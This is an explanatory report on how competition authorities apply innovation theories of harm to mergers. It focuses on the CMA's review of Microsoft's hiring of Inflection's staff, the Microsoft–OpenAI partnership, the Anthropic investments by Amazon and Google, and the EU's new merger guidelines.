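# Innovation theories of harm in merger review of AI lab deals

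## How a merger can reduce innovation, and how authorities test for it

Competition authorities review mergers to stop those that would leave customers worse off. Usually they worry that prices will rise because customers can no longer play two sellers of similar products off against each other. But an authority can also object because the merged firm would do less research, do it more slowly or bring out a narrower range of products. Lawyers call an authority's account of how a merger would damage competition a "theory of harm". An innovation theory of harm is one based on these effects on research and products, and it can succeed even if no price would rise.

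Companies that build foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) compete largely by releasing better models, so the theory that a merger can reduce innovation should apply to them. Since late 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have between them examined Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Only the CMA tested whether a deal would harm innovation, in its review of Microsoft–Inflection.

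### Two questions in every review

That outcome has to do with how authorities must establish that they have the power to review a deal before they can assess whether it would harm competition.

In the UK, the CMA can review a "relevant merger situation", which may arise from influence well short of control, and it objects if the deal would substantially lessen competition (SLC) in a UK market. The European Commission reviews "concentrations", or deals that bring a lasting change of control, if the companies' turnover is large enough, and it must show a significant impediment to effective competition (SIEC). US law prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The FTC and the Justice Department share enforcement and normally have to persuade a court to stop a deal. They set out their approach in the 2023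 Merger Guidelines, which do not bind the courts. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect after the change of administration.

### Why a merged firm may drop a project

Suppose lab B can spend 30 on a project with a 50% chance of earning 100, of which 60 would come from customers it takes from lab A. On its own, B expects to earn 50, so it goes ahead. If A and B merge, the 60 is no longer a gain, because the merged firm would have earned it from A's customers anyway. The expected gain falls to 20, which is less than the 30 the project costs, so the merged firm would drop it.

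| Who decides | Chance of success | Gain from success | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 | Goes ahead |
| A and B merged | 50% | 100 − 60 = 40 | 20 | 30 | Drops the project |
| A and B merged, with pooled computing | 80% | 100 − 60 = 40 | 32 | 30 | Goes ahead |

The last row reflects the merging firms' usual defence, that together they can do what neither could do as well alone. With 60 of the 100 coming from A, the merged firm needs a chance of success above 75% for the project to be profitable, so pooled computing that raised the chance to 70% would not be enough. If the chance stayed at the original 50%, the merged firm would go ahead only if less than 40 of the 100 came from A. An authority therefore wants to know both how closely the two firms compete and how much better they would be at research together.

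Dropping the project makes sense for the merged firm because it avoids an expected loss of 10. But customers often value a new product at more than they pay for it, and if that extra value would have been more than 10 on average, society loses when the firm drops the project.

Economists have long argued over the two sides of this example. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer has, because some of the new profit replaces profit that the monopolist already earns (the 60 in the example). Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), thought that large firms with some market power drove progress, since they could pay for research and expect to keep the rewards. His argument applies to the example too. If rivals could copy B's product at once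 and cut the prize from 100 to 50, B alone would expect only 25 and would not start.

Carl Shapiro, in *Competition and Innovation* (2012), argued that the two positions are compatible, and that an authority can resolve much of the question by looking at contestability, appropriability and synergies. Contestability is how much business a firm can win or save by offering customers something better. Appropriability is how much of an innovation's value the innovator gets to keep. Synergies are improvements in the ability to innovate from combining complementary assets, such as one lab's researchers and another's computers. A merger between close rivals reduces contestability almost by definition. Whether it also improves appropriability and synergies depends on facts that have to be proved.

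The example varies only B's decision, but in a real market A has its own projects and other labs react. Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti, who then worked in the Commission's competition department, accounted for this in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (2017). Each firm in their model chooses how much effort to put into discovering a product, and more effort costs more but raises the chance of success. After a merger, the two partners always reduce their effort because a success for one lowers the other's expected profit. Other firms increase theirs, though generally not by enough to make up the difference, and consumers end up worse off. In *Horizontal Mergers and Product Innovation* (2018), the same economists added an opposing effect. A merged firm can set the prices of its two products together, which makes success more profitable. In their simulations, the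 loss of rivalry had the larger effect.

Those results assume no cost savings and no sharing of knowledge between the partners, which are the benefits that merging firms claim. They also depend on how research works. Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo, in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation* (2018), showed that a merged firm may do better to close one of two overlapping labs and put more effort into the other, which can make innovation more likely. The models therefore give an authority a reason to scrutinize a merger of close research rivals, but they don't establish that the merger would reduce innovation.

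### Current rivals, future rivals and blocked rivals

In the example, a rival's current research is lost because both firms are already working on competing products and the merged firm would cut back. Authorities can sometimes identify the specific projects. When research is too early for that, the Commission looks at firms' capabilities more generally and at "innovation spaces", the areas in which firms direct their research before there is any product or market. This makes the theory more useful but also easier to apply too broadly. Maggiolino (2026) argues in *Winning the Next Round* that the concentration of capabilities should matter only when it weakens rivalry in innovation, and that merger control should not aim to equalize them.

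A merger can also remove a firm that does not compete yet but probably would have. In the extreme case, called a killer acquisition, an established firm buys a young one in order to end its project. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for such deals in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), using data on more than 16,000 drug projects. Drugs suit this kind of study because researchers can see whether two of them treat the same condition by the same mechanism, and can follow each one through development. Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own portfolio were about 23% less likely to continue in development than those that did not overlap. The gap was larger where the buyer faced little competition or had years left on its patent, as one would expect if buyers were protecting existing profits.

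From this the three economists conservatively estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. A disproportionate number of these fell just below the size at which US authorities had to be notified. Most acquisitions in the sample were therefore not killer acquisitions, even though the motive is strong in that industry. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"*, the 2019 Crémer report, written for the Commission, distinguished killer acquisitions from deals in digital markets, where large technology firms tend to integrate a start-up's project into their own products, which may well benefit users. Such deals can still cause harm, but an authority cannot demonstrate it by pointing to a cancelled project.

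Foreclosure instead harms research by firms outside the deal. The merged firm controls something that rivals need, and withholds it or supplies it on worse terms. Authorities ask whether the firm could do this, whether it would profit from it, and whether competition would suffer. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, bought Grail, a developer of blood tests for early-stage cancer. Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines to develop their tests, and in 2022 the Commission prohibited the deal because Illumina would have had reason to hold them back. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal, so its findings on innovation no longer had legal effect. In AI lab deals, the input that rivals need is more likely to be cloud computing.

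### Dow and DuPont

The Commission applied the theory most fully in its March 2017 decision on Dow and DuPont, two American chemical companies that both developed pesticides. The companies sold competing herbicides and insecticides, and the Commission expected prices to rise, a standard concern in merger review. It also found that the merged company would have had less incentive and ability to innovate than the two had separately.

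The Commission's case relied heavily on the structure of the industry. Only five companies (BASF, Bayer, Syngenta and the two merging companies) were active worldwide at every stage from discovering a new active ingredient to selling the finished product. The Commission found overlaps in particular innovation spaces, where the merged company would have reason to stop, delay or redirect one of two competing lines of research. It also concluded that research would fall across the whole industry, based on evidence that the merged company planned to spend less on developing new products and on the number of remaining innovators.

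The Commission cleared the merger on condition that DuPont sell a major part of its pesticide business, including its global research organisation. FMC, another American chemical company, bought the assets. Selling a few overlapping products would have dealt with prices, but if the harm was the loss of one of five research organisations, the remedy had to transfer a working research organisation to another company.

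Critics objected that the industry-wide finding did not depend on any identifiable product that farmers would have lost. They were right, but this is hard to avoid when the research has not yet produced anything. The Commission had the spending plans as evidence in addition to the economic models, and the same argument would be much weaker without evidence of that kind.

### What happens to research after mergers

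The evidence across many mergers mostly points toward less innovation. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026) reports that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups (the gap between prices and costs). Barbini and Renié wrote it for BEUC, a European consumer organisation that wants stricter merger control, so it is best read alongside academic work. *How Mergers Affect Innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) examines mergers between drug companies in Europe and finds that patenting and research spending fell substantially afterward at both the merged company and its rivals. The fall at rivals does not fit well with the 2017 model, in which rivals increase their research effort after a merger.

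Using US patents and deals from 1984 to 2006, Jan Bena and Kai Li found in *Corporate Innovations and Mergers and Acquisitions* (2014) that buyers that already had technological links with their targets produced more patents after the deal. This is more encouraging than the previous finding, but both can be right, since firms can work with related technology without selling to the same customers.

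Authorities cannot take a number from these findings and apply it to the next case. Companies do not merge at random. A drug company may seek a merger because its research is already declining, so a later fall in innovation may not be due to the merger. Haucap and colleagues used statistical matching and other methods to reduce this problem, but these cannot remove it entirely. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in AI, where much of the important work consists of trade secrets and very large training runs. There is decent evidence that mergers between research rivals often reduce innovation, but very little of it comes from AI labs.

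### Speculative harms and speculative benefits

Gönenç Gürkaynak, a competition lawyer, and David Teece, an economist, object that authorities apply a double standard by accepting speculative accounts of harm to innovation while dismissing as speculative merging firms' claims that a deal would help innovation. In the numerical example, such an authority would accept the 60 and reject the 80%.

An authority has reasons to treat the two differently. It can check the 60 against what customers and rivals tell it and against documents written before the deal. The 80% is a forecast by people who want the deal approved, about research they will control. B might also reach 80% without a merger, perhaps by renting the computing power. Accounts of harm do have to meet a standard of proof. Chambers' *Draft merger guidelines out* notes that the Commission's April 2026 draft of new merger guidelines sets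 out the test of "more likely than not" and accepts that the Commission bears the burden of proving harm.

Still, the objection has some force, because blocking a useful merger can prevent a project, and nobody will ever see that loss. Jenny (2026), in *The Innovation Clawback*, treats authorities' reluctance as a real problem and proposes holding firms to their promises. If a merger is anticompetitive but the parties have a well-founded innovation defence, the authority would judge them on results, and they would bear part of the risk that the innovation never arrives. Firms would then have less reason to exaggerate. But research can also fail when the promise was honest. A project with a true 80% chance of success fails one time in five, so an authority cannot tell from the result alone whether the original promise was false. Jenny accepts this and would have the merging firms bear some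 of the risk of bad luck, because they chose the deal.

### The EU guidelines of December 2026

The Commission has since moved some way toward both camps. On 7 December 2026 it adopted new Merger Guidelines, which apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027 and replace those of 2004 and 2008. They describe how the Commission will assess mergers, and the legal test is still the SIEC. The law firm Slaughter and May described the April draft as a recalibration, and the law firm Ashurst thought it largely formalised what the Commission was already doing.

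According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the EU's final guidelines give detailed guidance on how mergers affect innovation and investment, and cover potential killer acquisitions for the first time. They also explain how the Commission will weigh "dynamic efficiencies", which are benefits to innovation and investment that may take longer to appear. Paperjam's *Fusions* gives the example of two European manufacturers that want to make a cheaper battery but can't finance it alone. They may argue to the Commission that merging would let them make it, provided that their customers benefit too.

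The other new element is an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that the Commission regards as unproblematic and that involve research projects and innovative start-ups. The Commission's announcement of the final text does not give the Shield's thresholds. The April draft did, though the adopted figures may differ. The draft Shield covered purchases of a "small innovative company", and its conditions varied with the kind of overlap, as Wolters Kluwer explains.

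| Overlap between the merging firms | Condition for protection in the April 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| None, now or expected, in the same or closely related markets or innovation spaces | No further condition |
| One firm's research project and the other's existing business | Market share of no more than 40%, and at least three other independent firms with comparable research projects |
| Two research projects | At least three other independent firms with comparable research projects |
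| General research capabilities | Combined share below 25%, both in the innovation space and across the industry |
| Supplier and customer, or otherwise closely related markets | Combined share of no more than 40% |

Under an exception in the draft, an established firm buying a start-up with a research project could have the Shield's protection without meeting the conditions in the second row, as long as it was neither the largest firm in the market nor a "gatekeeper", a large platform company designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act. This was meant to help smaller firms catch up with the leader, but a buyer's rank in the market is only a rough guide to its incentives. In the numerical example, B's project could take 60 from lab A even if A were second in the market. A could then have bought B, dropped the project and kept the Shield's protection.

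Gatekeepers could still use the Shield under the draft if they met the ordinary conditions, but few of their purchases were likely to qualify. The draft also had a separate theory of harm, "entrenchment", for cases in which a dominant firm gains control of assets that make it harder for others to enter or expand. Wolters Kluwer expects acquisitions by leading firms to fall under that theory instead. It also warns that because gatekeepers often enter one another's markets, stricter treatment of their purchases could protect the gatekeeper already in a market.

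Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all gatekeepers, so the Shield would have offered them limited protection in their deals with Inflection, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the guidelines cover how the Commission assesses a merger once it has the power to review it, and they do not make an investment or a round of hiring a concentration.

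## Microsoft and Inflection: the innovation test applied

Inflection was a Californian start-up with its own foundation models and a free consumer chatbot, Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in 2022 to build a "personal AI" that would offer companionship as well as information. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan to be its chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's other staff went with them.

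Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team but did not buy the company. A deal in which one company hires most of another's team, often with a licence, is called an "acquihire". According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid separately for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It also enlarged an existing line of credit and had some of the engineers support Inflection during a transition. Inflection kept Pi and its technology, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

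### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

Under UK law a merger brings two "enterprises" under common ownership or control, and an enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise. It said that employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted theirs. It also said that Inflection still owned Pi and was free to license its technology to anyone.

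The CMA applied a test that the UK Supreme Court set out in 2015. Under that test, a buyer has acquired an enterprise, rather than "bare assets", if it gets something more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment on the open market, because those people and assets were already working together. Microsoft had got a team that had established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, and could move straight on to Microsoft's own products. The agreement not to sue was also a condition of the job offers, so the resignations were connected.

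The CMA also found that the team and its know-how would have been enough without the licence. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a model has little lasting value without people who can improve it. The decision matters for other deals because a company cannot avoid UK merger review simply by leaving the start-up's legal entity and patents behind.

### Counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's

The CMA also needed either enough UK turnover, which Inflection did not have, or a "share of supply" of at least 25%. The share-of-supply test requires both firms to supply the same kind of product in the UK and the merger to increase their combined share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to measure this, and it used visits made to chatbot websites in February 2024. On that measure, Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of 60–70%, with Inflection's Pi contributing 0–5%.

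ChatGPT accounted for nearly all of the rest. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's on the basis that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI, although a separate investigation of that partnership was still open. Without ChatGPT, Copilot (Microsoft's own chatbot) and Pi would have had a combined share of no more than 10%. On the measure the CMA used, its power to review the Inflection deal therefore depended on including OpenAI's products, though it might have found another measure that gave it jurisdiction.

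Microsoft objected that Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection, so the deal added nothing to Microsoft's market share. The CMA replied that Pi's share just before the deal was the best guide to the strength of the business whose team had moved to Microsoft.

### The evidence on innovation

The CMA opened its formal investigation on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September. At this first stage it asks only whether there is a realistic prospect of an SLC, a lower bar than showing that one is more likely than not. It examined the markets for consumer chatbots and for foundation models. In both, the theory of harm was the loss of a direct competitor, including in research and new products.

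The CMA stated a rule that makes any innovation theory easier to prove. When merging firms are developing products that may compete closely in the future, the CMA does not have to show that those products would probably have appeared or succeeded. In the earlier example, it could object to losing lab B's project even if the project's chance of success were below 50%. The odds still matter, because if the chance were 2%, B would expect to earn 2 from a project that costs 30 and would not pursue it even without the merger.

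The CMA thought Inflection's prospects were poor. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the CMA's data, well behind the ninth, and its share was flat in early 2024 while many rivals were growing.

| Chatbot | Share of UK visits, January 2024 | Share of UK visits, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Gemini | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude | 0–5% | 5–10% |
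| Copilot | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% | 0–5% |

These figures exclude visits through apps and cover only the 14 chatbots that Microsoft selected. The CMA accepted that the figures had material limitations in such a fast-changing market, and used them as a rough guide alongside other evidence.

Microsoft's internal documents supported the same conclusion. In them, Microsoft regularly tracked several other rivals but rarely mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to what Inflection was developing. Competing developers hardly knew Inflection. Some described it as one of many AI companies, and others had never assessed it.

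Inflection's main selling point was Pi's "emotional intelligence", its ability to pick up on how users felt and adapt its replies to suit. Competitors disagreed about how much this would matter, and nobody had an objective way to measure it. Several competitors pointed out that other chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, had similar abilities. The CMA concluded that rivals could readily copy Pi's features if users came to value them. That reduces both the harm from losing Pi, since users could get the features elsewhere, and the amount Inflection could have earned by inventing them.

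There was less evidence on foundation models because Inflection had barely begun selling to businesses. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's models but thought rivals were developing faster. Another could not name anything that made Inflection stand out.

The CMA concluded that Inflection "did not have any strong innovation capabilities compared to its competitors" and was unlikely to become a close competitor to Microsoft. It therefore found no realistic prospect of an SLC in either market.

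### How well the reasoning holds up

The CMA's conclusion was probably right, but some of its reasoning would be risky to apply to a stronger lab. In deciding whether it could review the deal, the CMA put the development team at the core of any chatbot or foundation model business. It also accepted that Inflection's talented engineers and managers gave the company an advantage. Yet when it assessed innovation, it judged that team largely by Pi's popularity and how much attention it got from rivals.

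The CMA had more direct evidence of Inflection's research ability. Microsoft and another party told it that Inflection's latest model performed about as well as many competitors' models on standard tests, and cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones. Getting similar results for less money is a research achievement, but the CMA did not weigh it in its published conclusions. The CMA also said it had compelling evidence of how hard it would be for Inflection to achieve its ambitions. It removed most of the detail from the published decision as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence was.

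Rivals' lack of interest in Inflection is better evidence about Microsoft's incentive to keep innovating than about what Inflection's own researchers might have produced. If Microsoft wasn't watching Inflection, competition from Inflection did not drive Microsoft's research, and Microsoft had no reason to slow down once Inflection was gone. But competitors have little reason to follow a small lab until it releases something good, and the CMA received no evidence from them on whether Inflection could have made Pi stronger.

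If Pi had succeeded and drawn users from other chatbots in proportion to their market shares, more than half would have come from ChatGPT. That is close to the 60 out of 100 in the example, although Microsoft had less to lose because it received only part of OpenAI's profits. Given how the CMA treated OpenAI, Microsoft therefore had some reason to prefer that Pi fail. The case for clearing the deal rests on Pi's low chance of success, so a deal involving a lab with the same market share but better prospects ought to be decided differently.

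The counterfactual is another weak point. The CMA compared the deal with the conditions before it, because nobody had proposed an alternative. This favoured the theory of harm in one respect, because it assumed that Inflection would have carried on despite its difficulties. But it left out the possibility that the team would have joined a smaller rival or started again. To show that new competitors could easily appear, Microsoft gave the CMA examples of AI teams that had left for start-ups and grown into strong competitors. The same examples suggest that a good team can matter more in its next company than in its current one.

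The CMA looked only at the loss of a direct competitor. It did not examine whether hiring the team would entrench Microsoft's position more broadly, or whether a series of similar deals was reducing the number of independent labs.

### The case that Microsoft was co-opting a rival

*Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov, 2025) examines that wider pattern. The paper, written for the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit that promotes competition, covers three deals from 2024: Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. In each, a large technology company hired a start-up's founders and many or most of its staff, took a non-exclusive licence, and left behind a company that no longer competed to build foundation models. Kazimirov calls an acquisition "cooptive" if an established firm uses it to absorb a young company before that company becomes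 a serious threat. Unlike in a killer acquisition, the buyer may put the team to good use. The harm is that the team no longer works for a company with a reason to displace the buyer.

Kazimirov looks for signs of this motive in the terms of the deals and in what followed. He argues that a non-exclusive licence, which normally reassures because rivals can buy one too, offers little protection when the technology soon becomes obsolete without its engineers. The CMA had relied on the same fact to call Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger. Kazimirov also treats the end of a start-up's own product as a clear sign of harm unless some benefit offsets it, and all three start-ups gave up on competitive foundation models.

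The CMA has the stronger argument on Inflection. A start-up may stop building models because a large company wanted it out of the way or because it could no longer afford to continue, and the outcome looks the same. The price can help distinguish the two. If Microsoft had been paying to remove a serious threat, Inflection's investors could have demanded a share of the profits Microsoft was protecting. Kazimirov reports that the investors got back about 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment, and accepts that this is hard to call a premium. Kazimirov also admits that the founders may have realized they were falling behind, and rates the deal as less worrying than Google's with Character.AI.

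Later events give each side some support. The CMA found that the former Inflection team had continued its consumer AI work inside Microsoft, so Microsoft had not simply shut the project down. In August 2025 Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model the division had trained entirely in-house. It entered in 13th place in the text rankings at LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. That ranking suggests that the Inflection team had not been about to overtake OpenAI. But Microsoft AI had also recruited from elsewhere, so the result is only a rough guide to the Inflection team's ability.

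Kazimirov credits the three deals with helping the buyers release new models, and cites Microsoft's Phi-4 of December 2024 as an example. Phi-4 is weak evidence of a benefit, since Microsoft had released the first Phi model in 2023, before it hired anyone from Inflection. Kazimirov is more persuasive in questioning whether Microsoft would feel as much pressure as Inflection had to bring the team's work to market. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models in its products, whereas Inflection on its own had to build good models or give up.

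In August 2024, Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its computers while it built its business products. By April 2025, according to Kazimirov, it had stopped competing on foundation models altogether. Customers therefore had one fewer independent developer to choose from, though they might soon have lost Inflection even without the deal if it was already running out of options. Kazimirov's argument is stronger when applied to the three deals together. An authority that reviews deals with small labs one at a time could find each lab unimportant and clear every deal, even if one of those labs would have become a major competitor.

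### Why the EU never reached the merits

The deal was too small in turnover for the European Commission to review directly, but Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask it to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens to significantly affect competition in their territory. In its statement of 18 September 2024, the European Commission (2024) said it considered the deal a concentration because Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. Seven member states had referred the deal at the Commission's invitation.

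One of these was the Netherlands, whose competition authority, the ACM, explained in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it feared Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, which would leave customers with fewer options and slow chatbot innovation. It also thought Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time, while the CMA saw almost no growth in UK visits in early 2024. Both could be true, since Pi launched in May 2023 and may have grown quickly before levelling off. A full EU review could have settled this with data from more countries.

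The EU's Court of Justice ended that possibility on 3 September 2024, the day before the CMA's decision, when it ruled on Illumina's purchase of Grail. The Court's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that the Commission may not encourage or accept a referral from a national authority that lacks the power to review the deal under its own law. Companies must be able to work out in advance whether a deal needs review and by whom. All seven member states withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision. The ACM then renewed its call for a "call-in power", which would let it review selected deals below the usual thresholds and refer them to the Commission.

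Germany already had a merger control test based on the price of a deal as well as turnover. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (November 2024), the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection and had paid more than the required €400 million. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so the authority closed the case without assessing competition. The value test is meant to cover young companies whose value is high relative to their sales, but the requirement for German operations can still exclude a company whose main asset is its research team.

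### Acquihires since Inflection

No authority appears to have decided since then whether an AI acquihire harmed innovation. The most important later case is Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence from Groq and hired its chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny of the deal.

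According to a New York Times report cited in 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, the department had not reached a conclusion and might fine Nvidia, but was not expected to seek to undo the deal. A fine would punish Nvidia for avoiding review, but the department would not have to show that the deal had reduced research on AI chips.

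## Microsoft–OpenAI and the Anthropic investments: reviews that stopped at jurisdiction

Microsoft has put far more money into OpenAI than it paid in the Inflection deal, yet no authority has decided whether the OpenAI partnership reduced innovation. The CMA and the European Commission each concluded that it was not a merger they could review. The CMA also closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic without assessing their effects on competition.

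### Why a bigger investment may not be a new merger

UK law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence over the company's policy, meaning how it behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals. The next is de facto control, where an investor can determine that policy in practice without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes.

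A merger arises when an investor first reaches one of these levels or moves up from one to another. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, starting from completion or from when it receives the material facts, whichever is later. After that, the investor can add money and influence without creating a new merger, as long as it stays at the same level. This gives companies certainty, since otherwise any new contract between an investor and a start-up could reopen an old deal. But material influence covers a wide range, so an investor can become much more powerful without reaching the next level.

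According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. The CMA did not investigate at the time because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK, and it would probably have struggled to show that the deal was large enough to review. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, it sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again took no action, because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreements did not change that. ChatGPT was already on the market, but the time limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed. The CMA could now review the partnership only if Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control.

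### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back by the evening of 21 November, and a largely new board followed. The CMA thought Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI in the process, and began investigating on 8 December.

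After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of Altman's dismissal and return. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition, and Microsoft did not have the final say over the new board. The CMA's reading is reasonable, though an offer to employ a lab's entire workforce puts a great deal of pressure on its board. Under the CMA's reasoning on Inflection, hiring that workforce could itself have been a merger.

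Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion committed, but its formal rights were modest. It had no seat on the board, and its vetoes were mostly those that financial investors normally get. It could send a non-voting observer to board meetings from December 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up that right. The CMA found that Microsoft had still used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. That position weakened in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks.

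The best evidence of control concerned computing power. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier for years, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on the lab. The arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision, the two companies loosened it. Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal over most new capacity and let OpenAI build data centres with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only supplier of computing for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

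Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions including artificial general intelligence, although OpenAI could sell the technology too. The evidence on how Microsoft used its commercial rights was mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the company still built its product on OpenAI's API. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple to put ChatGPT features on Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have accepted it.

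OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024, it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The CMA removed the list of inputs and most of the examples from the published decision, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the examples were.

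On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy, so there was no new merger. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The decision would have been closer on the terms that applied a few months earlier. *Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may even have changed some terms in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA got some of what a remedy might have achieved, but without any power to hold the companies to those changes.

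The CMA stated that its decision was not "a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. It had spent 15 months considering whether there was a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) lists a formal inquiry that opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day.

### Two reviews of Anthropic, two other reasons to stop

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and the rest in March 2024, through loans convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider and gained the right to be consulted on significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) treats such rights and supply agreements as factors that can contribute to material influence. But the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence, because the deal was too small to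 fall within its jurisdiction. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no measure by which the two companies together supplied 25% of any good or service in the UK.

Google also held non-voting shares and convertible loans, supplied Anthropic with computing power and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did decide whether Google had material influence over Anthropic, and found that it did not. Google had no votes or board seat. It had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar rights and did not necessarily want the same things from Anthropic. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Internal documents showed plenty of contact with Google, but most of it was technical.

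| Deal | CMA decision | Control | UK size tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left open | Neither met |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover too low; share of supply left open |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, no move to de facto control | Left open |

The published facts suggest that Amazon, as Anthropic's main supplier, had more influence over it than Google did, though Amazon's own models were less prominent. Google had one of the world's leading models, which competed directly with Anthropic's. The CMA had jurisdiction only if the investor had enough influence and the deal was large enough.

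The CMA also needed to know the terms. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's investment. An authority that finds partnerships through press releases can easily miss the most important rights.

### The European Commission turns to exclusivity

In January 2024 the European Commission announced in *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024) that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. Its test was harder to meet than the CMA's because it required lasting control rather than just material influence.

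Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced the result in a speech on 28 June 2024 (full text in IEU Monitoring, 2024). After reviewing the 2023 investment and Altman's dismissal and return, the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Vestager said the Commission would instead use its antitrust rules, which cover anticompetitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position and do not require a merger. It was asking for more information on whether exclusivity clauses between the two companies could harm competitors.

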